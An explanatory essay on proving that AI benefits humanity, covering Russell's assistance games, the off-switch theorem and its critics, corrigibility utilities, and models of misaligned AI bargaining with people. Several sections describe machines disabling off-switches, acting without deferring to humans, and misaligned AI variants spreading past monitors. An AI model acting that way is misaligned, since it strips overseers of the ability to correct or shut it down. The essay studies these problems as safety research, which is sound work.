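# Can AI be proved to benefit humanity? Defining benefit and its relation to existential safety

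## The claim and the words it uses

An AI system is provably beneficial if someone can show, from stated assumptions, that it benefits the whole of human society. Showing this would require at least a definition of benefit that fits each person, a rule for getting from individual benefit to benefit for everyone, a description of the world in which the system acts, and a proof from that description that the system is beneficial. The best-known theorems cover a small part of this, mainly the case of one machine helping one person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggested that human survival is a firmer basis than benefit. They argued that a system that benefits everyone should leave humanity able to avoid extinction, and that people may find it easier to agree about extinction than about benefit.

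### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase belongs to the research programme of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay for Edge.org, Russell (2014) wanted AI "provably aligned with human values". Within two months, his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI", with an asterisk on each of the first two words, followed by the line "Yes, but how?" He gave that talk on 3 January 2015, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

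Asked what "provably aligned" meant in the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said the statement was "deliberately provocative", because proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped one might still prove that a machine will learn most of what people value, since their behaviour reveals much of it. Some values would remain that the machine does not understand or that people disagree about, but he thought a machine that got the basics right should be one that "cannot be very harmful". Proving this would establish a limit on harm, which is much weaker than proving benefit.

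Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). CHAI's mission, according to its *About* page, is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". According to the same page, the meaning of "beneficial" depends on properties of humans, so the work must also draw on the social sciences.

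In his slides for a talk titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove the "desired theorem" that the human is better off with the robot. He would then move the framework "gradually towards reality". The theorem's baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared, is life without the robot, and the theorem concerns only one human. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) could list a theorem of this kind for a simple game between one person and one robot. Critch and Krueger write about systems that benefit the whole of human society, which is a much larger aim.

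### Three claims in ARCHES

Andrew Critch was a researcher at CHAI when he wrote ARCHES with David Krueger of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The report goes through twenty-nine directions of AI research and asks how each bears on the risk of human extinction. Section 2.9 lists debates that the two authors chose to stay out of, and one of these is the question of what makes AI "beneficial". They give it a short passage, which contains three claims:

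1. An AI system with a proof of benefit to all of humanity should leave humanity able to avoid extinction, whichever broadly agreeable definition of benefit one picks.
2. Work on preventing extinction has to deal with problems and solutions on a global scale, and it may therefore yield mathematical and algorithmic techniques for securing other global benefits and reducing other global risks.
3. Provable beneficence is a more general problem than existential safety, and a harder one to get agreement on, because people's preferences are ill-defined, plastic and not in universal agreement.

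Critch and Krueger claim that being beneficial implies preserving the ability to avoid extinction, but they hedge this implication oddly. It covers "any" broadly agreeable definition of benefit, yet the beneficial system preserves the ability only "by most definitions". If the implication held for every agreeable definition of benefit, "most" would be unnecessary. Perhaps "most" refers to the other loose terms in the sentence, such as what counts as preserving an ability, or perhaps they just wanted to allow for exceptions. They offer no argument for the implication.

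Still, the implication would be useful if true. Critics could reject any definition or proof of benefit that allowed humanity to lose the ability to avoid extinction, even without knowing in full what benefit is. The word "ability" matters too, because humanity could keep this ability and fail to use it. Critch and Krueger explicitly allow for extinction that is in some way wilful.

ARCHES introduces the claim about techniques with "Conversely", but the actual converse would be that any system which preserves humanity's ability to avoid extinction benefits everyone. That is false, since a program that does nothing preserves the ability and helps nobody. Critch and Krueger's claim is a guess about how research spreads, and they hedge it with "might". No theorem could settle it, because the answer depends on which methods people developed against extinction and where else those methods worked.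 Elsewhere, ARCHES is cautious about this kind of transfer and warns that safety techniques which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

Each of the three adjectives names a separate problem in defining benefit. If preferences are ill-defined, there may be no fact for a machine to discover about what a person wants. If they are plastic, they change, and the machine may be what changes them. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media algorithms that select content to get clicks and learn to make their users more predictable. If people want incompatible things, somebody has to decide how to weigh them. Russell recognises these problems. His 2019 slides describe real humans as heterogeneous and inconsistent, with "plastic/adaptive preferences", and the essay leaves open both how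 to decide for people whose preferences change and how to decide among several people. The two programmes therefore agree on what makes benefit hard to define. CHAI's mission requires its researchers to address these difficulties, whereas Critch and Krueger say that one would need to "address or dissolve" the question of what benefiting humanity means, and decline to debate it.

They are also tentative about the contrast with extinction, writing that it "might be easier" to agree on which scenarios count as human extinction, or at least on the general goal of avoiding them all.

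ARCHES does not spell out a link between the first claim and the third. If benefit to all includes the ability to avoid extinction, then any proof of benefit to all also proves that this ability survives, so proving benefit is at least as hard as proving that the ability survives. But Critch and Krueger stress a difficulty that comes before the proof, which is writing down what the theorem is supposed to say.

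### What existential safety means

In ARCHES, existential safety means preventing human extinction, and that definition is enough for the three claims. Two related ideas are easy to confuse with existential safety.

"AI safety" can mean ordinary product safety. Keeping a self-driving car on the road, for example, addresses what Critch calls an acute risk, a bad event at a particular place and time. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about ARCHES, he complained that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for existential safety, so he kept hearing that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". He also saw a mathematical similarity between product safety and existential safety, in a passage from the interview quoted in the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology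 in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. Engineers want to keep a car in states where it is on the road and not overheating, and existential safety means keeping the world in states where humans exist.

Even if engineers made every car and household robot safe, humanity might still die out from side effects of many AI systems interacting, which no single manufacturer had reason to prevent. Critch and Krueger also wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of the time posed no existential risk because they were too limited in capability and scope. Their distinction between the two kinds of safety does not depend on that judgement.

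The other related concept is existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* includes any catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", with extinction as one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the term "existential risk", also uses it broadly, to include futures of deep suffering or permanent confinement to a bad social order. Critch has used both senses. In a post after ARCHES, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he extended AI existential safety to risks at least as morally significant as extinction.

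The value of a proof depends on which sense of "existential safety" it uses. An AI system that kept the human species alive for ever in misery would be existentially safe in the narrow sense but not in the wide one, and hardly anyone would call it beneficial.

### What a proof can establish

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. In a proof about an AI system, the premises include a description of the machine and a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. The theorem then has the form "if the world is as the model describes, the system has property B". The proof guarantees this conditional statement, but it doesn't show that the world is as the model describes, which is an empirical question.

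Russell explained this to Quanta Magazine using the example of air traffic control. The software is a set of bits, the planes are physical objects, and what people care about is that no two planes collide. Proving that requires a very conservative description of the physical side, in which planes can accelerate only within a certain envelope. The theorem holds for real planes as long as they stay within that envelope. If a plane goes outside it, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the planes won't collide.

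In the same interview, Russell discussed a case closer to AI. DQN is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by trying to raise the score. Russell thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, as written, could never change its goal of optimising the score, because all its actions lie inside the game. If the program had a robot arm, it could reach into the console and alter the mechanism that produces the score, so a proof would have to cover the arm, the console and the room. Russell called that a more difficult proof. The assumption that the program can act only inside the game, which was obviously true before, would now be false even though the learning program had not changed.

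Russell also raised a limit that comes from logic. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If an AI system could rewrite itself into any program, nobody could prove that all its possible successors were safe. This rules out a general method of checking every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs whose designers restrict how they can change. He said that researchers knew little about how much a system's experience of the world would shape its next version, so it was unclear how much the limit mattered in practice.

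Proofs of benefit face an extra problem that air traffic control mostly avoids, because everybody knows what a collision is. Property B in a theorem about benefit has to be a formula, and if the formula omits something people care about, even a flawless proof won't show that the system is beneficial. Existential safety has a smaller version of this problem. Critch and Krueger point out in a footnote that a claim that a system will not "bring about" unsurvivable conditions means little until someone defines the phrase. They leave open whether a system brings about such conditions if it builds a second system that makes the Earth unlivable.

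### Three forms of guarantee

Even with a given model and definition of benefit, "the system benefits everyone" can mean three different things. Let b(i, w) be how much better off person i is than in the baseline if outcome w occurs, with negative values representing losses.

The strictest guarantee requires b(i, w) ≥ 0 for every person i and every outcome w that the model allows. Russell's air traffic theorem is of this type, since no collision occurs anywhere inside the envelope. Replacing ≥ with > would require everyone to gain, not just avoid a loss.

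A weaker, high-probability guarantee is that the chance of nobody losing is at least 1 − δ, where δ is some small number. Russell's 2015 slides mention theorems on "probably approximately aligned learning", a name that echoes a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, in which a learner's error stays below a chosen bound with a chosen probability. Such guarantees weaken with repetition. Critch imagines a million operations involving AI, any one of which could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. To be just 55% sure that all of them are safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance that all are safe is roughly 37%, provided the operations are independent.

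The last form, benefit in expectation, requires only that the probability-weighted average of b(i, w) be at least zero for each person. It is the closest to Russell's own definition, which measures how beneficial a machine is by how far its actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives". Benefit in expectation concerns a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a person can have it without benefiting in outcome, or benefit in outcome without having it.

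A guarantee for every outcome implies the two weaker ones, but neither of those implies the other. In an invented example, a system has a 99% chance of improving each person's life by 1 unit and a 1% chance of causing extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 50 units per person, the average is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, so the system is beneficial in expectation. If it counts as a loss of 200, the average is 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01, so the system is not. With δ set at 1%, the high-probability guarantee holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the rare loss.

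Critch and Krueger do not say which kind of guarantee they mean by "provably benefits", and their first claim is much easier to defend if the guarantee covers every outcome than if it holds only in expectation. A guarantee for every outcome rules out extinction as long as extinction leaves at least one person worse off. A guarantee in expectation can allow some chance of extinction, and how large a chance depends on the numbers someone assigns to the outcomes.

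## Proving that an assistant benefits one person

Russell and his colleagues have proved theorems that give conditions under which a person does no worse with a machine than without it. In the basic version, the person knows what she wants and the machine has to learn it.

### The assistance game

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and a machine optimises it. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and defend itself against interference. He proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

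1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a mathematical version of these principles. A human and a machine share a payoff that depends on a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define a game that runs as follows:

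1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a value of θ from a fixed probability distribution. The human sees both, but the machine sees only the state.
2. Both players choose an action. The human's choice can depend on the state and on θ, the machine's only on the states and actions so far.
3. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the players choose again. Each aims for the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

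The machine begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After the human acts, the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a human with those preferences would have acted that way. The machine therefore needs a model of how people behave as well as a prior over what they want.

Uncertainty about θ matters mainly because the machine can learn more about θ during the game. If it could get no more evidence, it could average over all the possible payoffs and treat the average as a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

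A game in Russell's slides shows how this learning works. A person values p paperclips and s staples at θp + (1 − θ)s dollars, with θ = 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches, and then the robot makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples or fifty of each. Without the robot, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. But someone who cared only about staples would do the same, so the robot would then make ninety staples, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes fifty of each, for a total of $51.00.

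This works only if she knows how the robot will interpret her. If she behaves as though she were alone, she ends up with less than if the robot had ignored her, because it would also have made fifty of each based on its prior.

### When the machine has non-negative value

Under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human, meaning she is at least as well off with it as without it. This is the result closest to a proof of benefit, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* credits it to the 2016 paper that introduced CIRL.

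The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives some probability. Suppose a machine's prior gives probability only to outcomes in which an action brings a person between 10 and 60 units of utility, when in fact she would lose 30. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so no evidence can raise the probability of a loss above zero, and the machine takes the harmful action. A biased prior includes the truth but gives it too little probability, so the machine may act before it has seen enough evidence to correct the mistake.

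These assumptions are weaker than the standard model's requirement that someone state the objective correctly. But they are still claims about a real person's values, and nobody can prove them from the machine's code.

Russell lists further results for assistance games. A machine that lacks information about the value of some feature of the world will generally leave it unchanged, and even a machine that has no information about a person's preferences will take actions that widen her options. The best-known of these concerns the off-switch.

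### The off-switch theorem

A machine with a fixed objective usually can't achieve that objective once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proved that uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth restates their theorem and challenges its assumptions.

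The machine in this game considers an action that would give the human utility U, but the machine does not know U. It can act at once, for a payoff of U, do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. If she approves, the payoff is U, and if she rejects the proposal, which amounts to switching the machine off, the payoff is 0.

The theorem assumes that the human approves exactly when U ≥ 0. Write E for the average according to the machine's prior. The gain from deferring is

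Δ = E[value of deferring] − max(E[U], 0),

and the theorem states that Δ ≥ 0, with Δ > 0 whenever the machine gives some probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0. The proof is short. With a human who answers correctly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. In every case this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as doing nothing, so it is at least as good on average.

In Russell's example, an assistant named Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's prior for her utility from the booking is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance of saying no and getting 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

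Even if Rob is fairly confident that Alice will like the hotel, it should still ask her. With a uniform prior from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of asking equals the average loss that Alice's veto prevents. It has shrunk from 8 to 0.5 because Rob now expects very little loss.

When Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, she is protected in every outcome because the worst she can get is 0. Rob's prior affects only whether Rob asks. This guarantee is strong for one person, but it depends heavily on her answers being correct.

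### Machines that decline to learn

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compare their argument to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good considered someone who can choose an action now or first learn which of several possibilities E is true. In symbols,

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where each maximum runs over the available actions f. The left side is the average value of learning first and choosing afterwards, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Learning can't make things worse on average, because one can always stick with the original choice.

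The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning doesn't change the agent's options or utilities, and that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalisation (that is, by Bayes' rule). The second assumption fails if, for example, Rob's question changes what Alice wants. Neth sets such cases aside and concentrates on the other two assumptions.

Some theories of rational choice, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such agents sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. In an invented example, an action has a 20% chance of making Alice better off by 10 and an 80% chance of making her worse off by 40. She always says yes when she would gain, and mistakenly says yes in 2.5% of the cases where she would lose. If Rob asks and follows her answer, there is a 20%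 chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 40. That is worth 1.2 on average, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would ask. Now suppose Rob starts from the worst outcome and weights each possible improvement by the square of its probability. Asking is then worth −40 + 0.98² × 40 + 0.2² × 10, or about −1.2, so Rob neither asks nor acts, even though it would act on a yes if it heard one. Doing nothing is harmless here, but where acting looks like the safe option, the same kind of agent could act without asking.

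Agents that use ranges of probabilities when they lack evidence for precise ones can also refuse free information. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth argues that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity and might want a machine that acts for them to share that attitude.

Certainty about updating is harder to secure by design. Conditionalisation is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes the travelling salesperson problem. Even approximate conditionalisation is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems. A real machine will therefore update imperfectly. A sophisticated one would also recognise that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that an agent assigning any nonzero probability to such failures should reject free information in some situations.

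This disproves a claim about all situations, but it does not show how often the bad situations arise. A machine that updates nearly perfectly might still ask in almost every case that matters.

### Misleading answers

Neth's other objection doesn't require an unusual decision theory. Suppose Rob satisfies all of Good's conditions, but there is a small probability ε that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie, deceive herself, or answer strategically.

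With the prior from −10 to 90, asking is now worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is still worth 40, so it is the better choice once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth works out the case in the middle row of this table, and the other rows repeat the calculation for a less confident and a more confident Rob.

| Rob's prior for Alice's utility | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, with no errors | Error rate above which Rob books at once |
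|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | about 0.01% |

For any error rate above zero, some prior is confident enough to make Rob act without asking.

Rob can satisfy Good's theorem and still not ask, because deferring takes away an option. If Rob defers, Rob has to do what Alice answers, whereas Good's agent learns something and then chooses freely. If Rob could listen and then decide, listening would never hurt. But with an error rate of 2%, Rob would still value the booking at about 2.8 after a no from Alice and would book anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

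A designer might try to fix the problem by making Rob certain that people's answers are accurate. Neth doubts that this is feasible, and he thinks such a machine would do badly at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. The designer would also be deliberately giving Rob a false model of people, and deference can fail when a machine has the wrong model of the person. For the latter point, Neth cites *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) and Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

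Perhaps Rob shouldn't always defer. Neth notes that Milli and her colleagues argue this for cases where people behave irrationally, and the example partly supports their view. If Rob's prior is accurate and Alice errs 2% of the time, she gets 40 on average when Rob books at once and 39.68 when it asks. A machine that doesn't defer can therefore be beneficial in expectation, though Alice then has a 10% chance of a loss she cannot veto.

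But this defence depends on the prior being accurate. The off-switch theorem was attractive because designers didn't have to get the machine's objective exactly right, since the machine would ask anyway. If people can make mistakes, though, whether it asks depends on its prior, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior is easier to write down than a correct objective. He applies this to Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough in its prior, it would go ahead without asking.

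Neth accepts that machines might defer in most cases, but replies that a single exception could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. He also describes a general dilemma for provable benefit. Strong assumptions about how a machine reasons allow interesting theorems, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker ones apply widely but prove little. He leaves open whether someone will find assumptions in between.

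### Deference by design

One way round Neth's objections is to reward deference directly, so that it no longer has to follow from uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in this order of priority:

1. It waits for human approval.
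2. It keeps the off-switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible side effects.
5. It does its task.

The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference, honesty or caution. The assistant receives +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits whenever waiting is possible, leaves the switch usable and sends only true messages. The agent does this even if the human makes mistakes and whatever each side can observe, so a 2% error rate no longer matters. (In ordinary off-switch games where each side sees only part of the situation, giving the human more information can actually weaken the machine's incentive to wait.)

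A machine that always asks before acting can still do harm, for instance if its owner approves everything. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can have either one without the other. He needs two further assumptions to show that the task's expected value to the human is at least zero. The first is that the human is vigilant, meaning that she switches the machine off whenever the information available to her makes the action look worse on average than shutdown. The second is that shutdown has non-negative value on average. A vigilant human doesn't have to know U exactly, but she can't approve actions carelessly. The result about benefit therefore depends on human competence, which the theorem about deference did not assume.

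Nayebi also has a theorem for many rounds, with machines that only approximate the five utilities. It bounds the probability of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step. Its guarantee of benefit is informative only if the machine achieves the best possible result every time. Let B be the largest task utility possible in one step, and let g be the lowest expected task utility in any situation without a safety failure. The error the guarantee allows is proportional to g − B, and Nayebi notes that the bound is informative only if g ≥ B. An expected utility can't exceed the maximum, so g has to equal B and the allowed error is zero.

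The theorem also restricts the discount factor γ, the number by which the machine multiplies the value of each successive step. It requires α₄, the weight of the fourth utility, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is itself greater than 4α₄. γ must therefore be below 1/9, but designers of learning systems often choose values close to 1. The single-round theorem has neither problem, but it covers only one decision.

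### Finding good strategies

The assistance-game results apply to a machine that has already found an optimal strategy. Finding one is difficult because the machine has to plan for everything the person might want. Earlier experiments used fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

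A standard learning algorithm, PPO, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own program, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one.

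Training also required simulated people. Simulations that pursued the goal almost optimally predicted real players badly and built much faster than them. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of real behaviour, recorded in 18 sessions with five people. Theorems that assume a person acts optimally have the same problem, and it is more serious because there is no training data to correct the assumption.

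Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a program fine-tuned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. After a practice round, each person built the same house in all four conditions, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation program 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Some participants noticed that after they had broken one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

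This is evidence of benefit compared with a person working without the machine, which is the baseline in Russell's theorem. But the study was small, and its task suits the theory unusually well because the person has a complete plan from the start and the score measures exactly how closely the house matches it.

Laidlaw and his colleagues did not prove that their program would play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee. In this version of the game, the human and the assistant play for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight,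 would have earned.

Their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that best total, minus a term that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Averaged over the rounds, this term shrinks towards zero. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the term grows only as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think this is false. The proof uses games in which the human's action is only a signal. Suppose she has k possible signals and each response by the assistant suits some of her possible preferences. A strategy assigns one response to each signal, so the best strategy picks the k responses that together suit as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem,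 for which guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best solution is NP-hard.

A guarantee of 63% of the best joint result doesn't ensure that the assistant benefits the person. If she could earn 0.9 per round alone and 1.0 with perfect help, the theorem would allow her to earn only 0.63 with the assistant, less than she would earn without it. The algorithms may well do better than their guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. The theorem also requires the human to follow an algorithm that the researchers prescribe, and the assistant to see the reward after every round.

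Preferences in this model can change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if an adversary can instead choose each preference in response to the earlier rounds, the players cannot guarantee even 63% of the best total, however long they play. In a game with ten preferences and nine signals, the adversary can hold the players to matching the preference in 50% of rounds on average, although some fixed pair of strategies would always have matched it in at least 90%. This is a worst case, since real people do not choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, but a general guarantee still needs some restriction on how preferences respond to the machine.

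### A machine with interests of its own

All these results assume that designers can give the machine the objective that the theorem requires. Economists study a similar problem in employment, where an employer has to find incentives that make an employee's work serve the employer's aims. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that a robot, unlike an employee, "has no interests of its own". That is true by definition of the robot in an assistance game, but whether it is true of the systems people build is an empirical question.

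Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers AI that does have goals of its own. In the model, humanity and the population of AI systems are two parties that divide one unit of resources. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff, where α measures alignment. At α = 1, both parties have the same payoff, as in an assistance game. At α = 0, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for something.

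Mohseni tests the hope that trade would keep people better off than they were before AI, whatever the AI cares about. Bargaining theory doesn't support this in general, because a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if negotiations failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI existed, for example if AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People could gain from such a bargain compared with no deal and still be worse off than if they had never built AI.

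People have two kinds of leverage over the AI in the model. One is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would lose without human labour and institutions. The other is the loss that people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce at full productivity with all the resources. If α = 0, people can stay above their old standard of living only if these two fractions add up to more than the share of resources they need to maintain it. If both fractions are zero, every unit of resources the AI leaves to people reduces its output.

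Alignment then has to replace leverage. For an AI that is fully independent of people, Mohseni derives the lower bound

α ≥ κx / (κx + b),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, x is the share that people need, and b is their payoff before AI, which is about 0.63 in the model. With x = 0.1, the bound is about 0.61 at κ = 10 and about 0.99 at κ = 1,000. The individual figures depend on the units of the two payoffs, but the bound approaches 1 in any fixed units if κx grows without limit.

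Mohseni bases this conclusion on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable, so the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to the value people get from them. If technology reduced the share of resources people need as fast as AI capability grew, the bound would stay below 1. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it, that more capable AI will depend less on people and that the losses people can inflict on it will become relatively smaller. An AI that could fully achieve its goals without taking people's resources might neither help nor harm them.

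The model also suggests that an aligned AI population may not stay aligned. If variants that keep more resources multiply faster, an AI that gives people a share is at a disadvantage to one that gives them nothing. Misaligned variants spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources that monitors remove from a variant they catch. For example, if aligned variants give people 10% of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the monitors must remove at least 20% of the resources of each one they catch.

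## What counts as a benefit to a person

In the last section, a machine benefited a person if it raised her payoff, a number that measures how well her preferences are satisfied. But preference satisfaction is only one account of what makes a life go well. A proof that a machine improves someone's life by this measure doesn't necessarily show that it improves her life by any other.

### Four accounts of a good life

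Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On preference accounts, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts. On objective-list accounts, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which concerns what a person is really able to do and be, including options she never takes up.

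These accounts can conflict when applied to the same AI assistant. In an invented example, Nora is a retired teacher who cannot drive because of poor eyesight, and she most wants to finish a history of her village. The assistant takes over her paperwork so that she can write, and it will arrange a lift whenever she asks. A year later the book is nearly done, but Nora finds the writing miserable and has hardly seen her friends.

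A hedonist would say the assistant has made Nora's life worse. On a preference account it has made her life better, because she is getting what she most wants. On an objective-list theory, the verdict depends on how much weight her achievement gets against her neglected friendships. On the capability approach she has gained, since she can now visit her friends whenever she likes. If the assistant had kept her at her desk by hiding her friends' invitations, she would still have got her book, but she would have lost options.

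Russell favors a preference-based account of benefit, though he uses the word "preferences" broadly. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that technologies should respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are". On this view, friendship counts as a benefit to Nora if she values it, even if she neglects her friends, but a good she does not care about at all does not count.

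### Benefit as capability

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) cites a survey in which roughly half of the ethics frameworks for AI did not mention conferring benefits. The paper formally defines benefit for AI systems, based on the capability approach.

In their model, a person has access to resources x, such as money, a home or an AI system she can buy. She has characteristics c, such as eyesight or the ability to read, and lives in a society with conditions s, such as roads, libraries and social norms. She chooses resources and a way of using them, f. The result is a list of things she does and is, which Sen calls functionings:

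y = f(x; s, c).

Her freedom, Q, is the set of all lists y she could bring about. Resources alone do not determine it. A two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but perhaps not to someone growing frail.

London and Heidari then define two further sets:

- Q* contains the options in Q that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability. They draw on Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play.
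- M contains the options in Q that are best by her own considered values. These values give each option a separate score for each of her life goals, such as work and family. An option is in M if no other option is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

Since there is no single scale, M can contain very different lives. An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if Q* is not empty afterwards and, for every life in M, the person still has an option that is at least as good by her values.

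Benefit also requires an improvement. A set improves if every old option has a new one at least as good, and some new option is strictly better than some old one. The benefit is weak if it improves only Q, judged by everyday preferences. For many people, a smart speaker that plays music without a phone is a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit, or assistance, must improve Q* or M. One of London and Heidari's examples is a system that plans meals and shopping for someone in early cognitive decline so she can stay independent.

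These formulas would need repair before anyone could use them in a theorem. Suppose Q contains a good option and a bad one, and a system changes nothing. Every old option has an equal among the new ones, and the good new option is better than the bad old one, so the useless system satisfies the formula for weak benefit. The formula for improving Q* has a worse gap. If a person cannot reach the minimum on some capability, her Q* is empty, so there is no old option for a new one to improve on. A system that lifts her above the minimum therefore fails the formula, although London and Heidari consider such benefits the most significant. Both gaps look repairable, and London and Heidari intend the definition as a common vocabulary for ethicists and AI developers, not as something to automate.

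The definition also applies only to the options a person has before she chooses, so Nora can receive a meaningful benefit from lifts she never takes. Such a guarantee differs from benefit in expectation and benefit in outcome because it leaves open what she does with her options.

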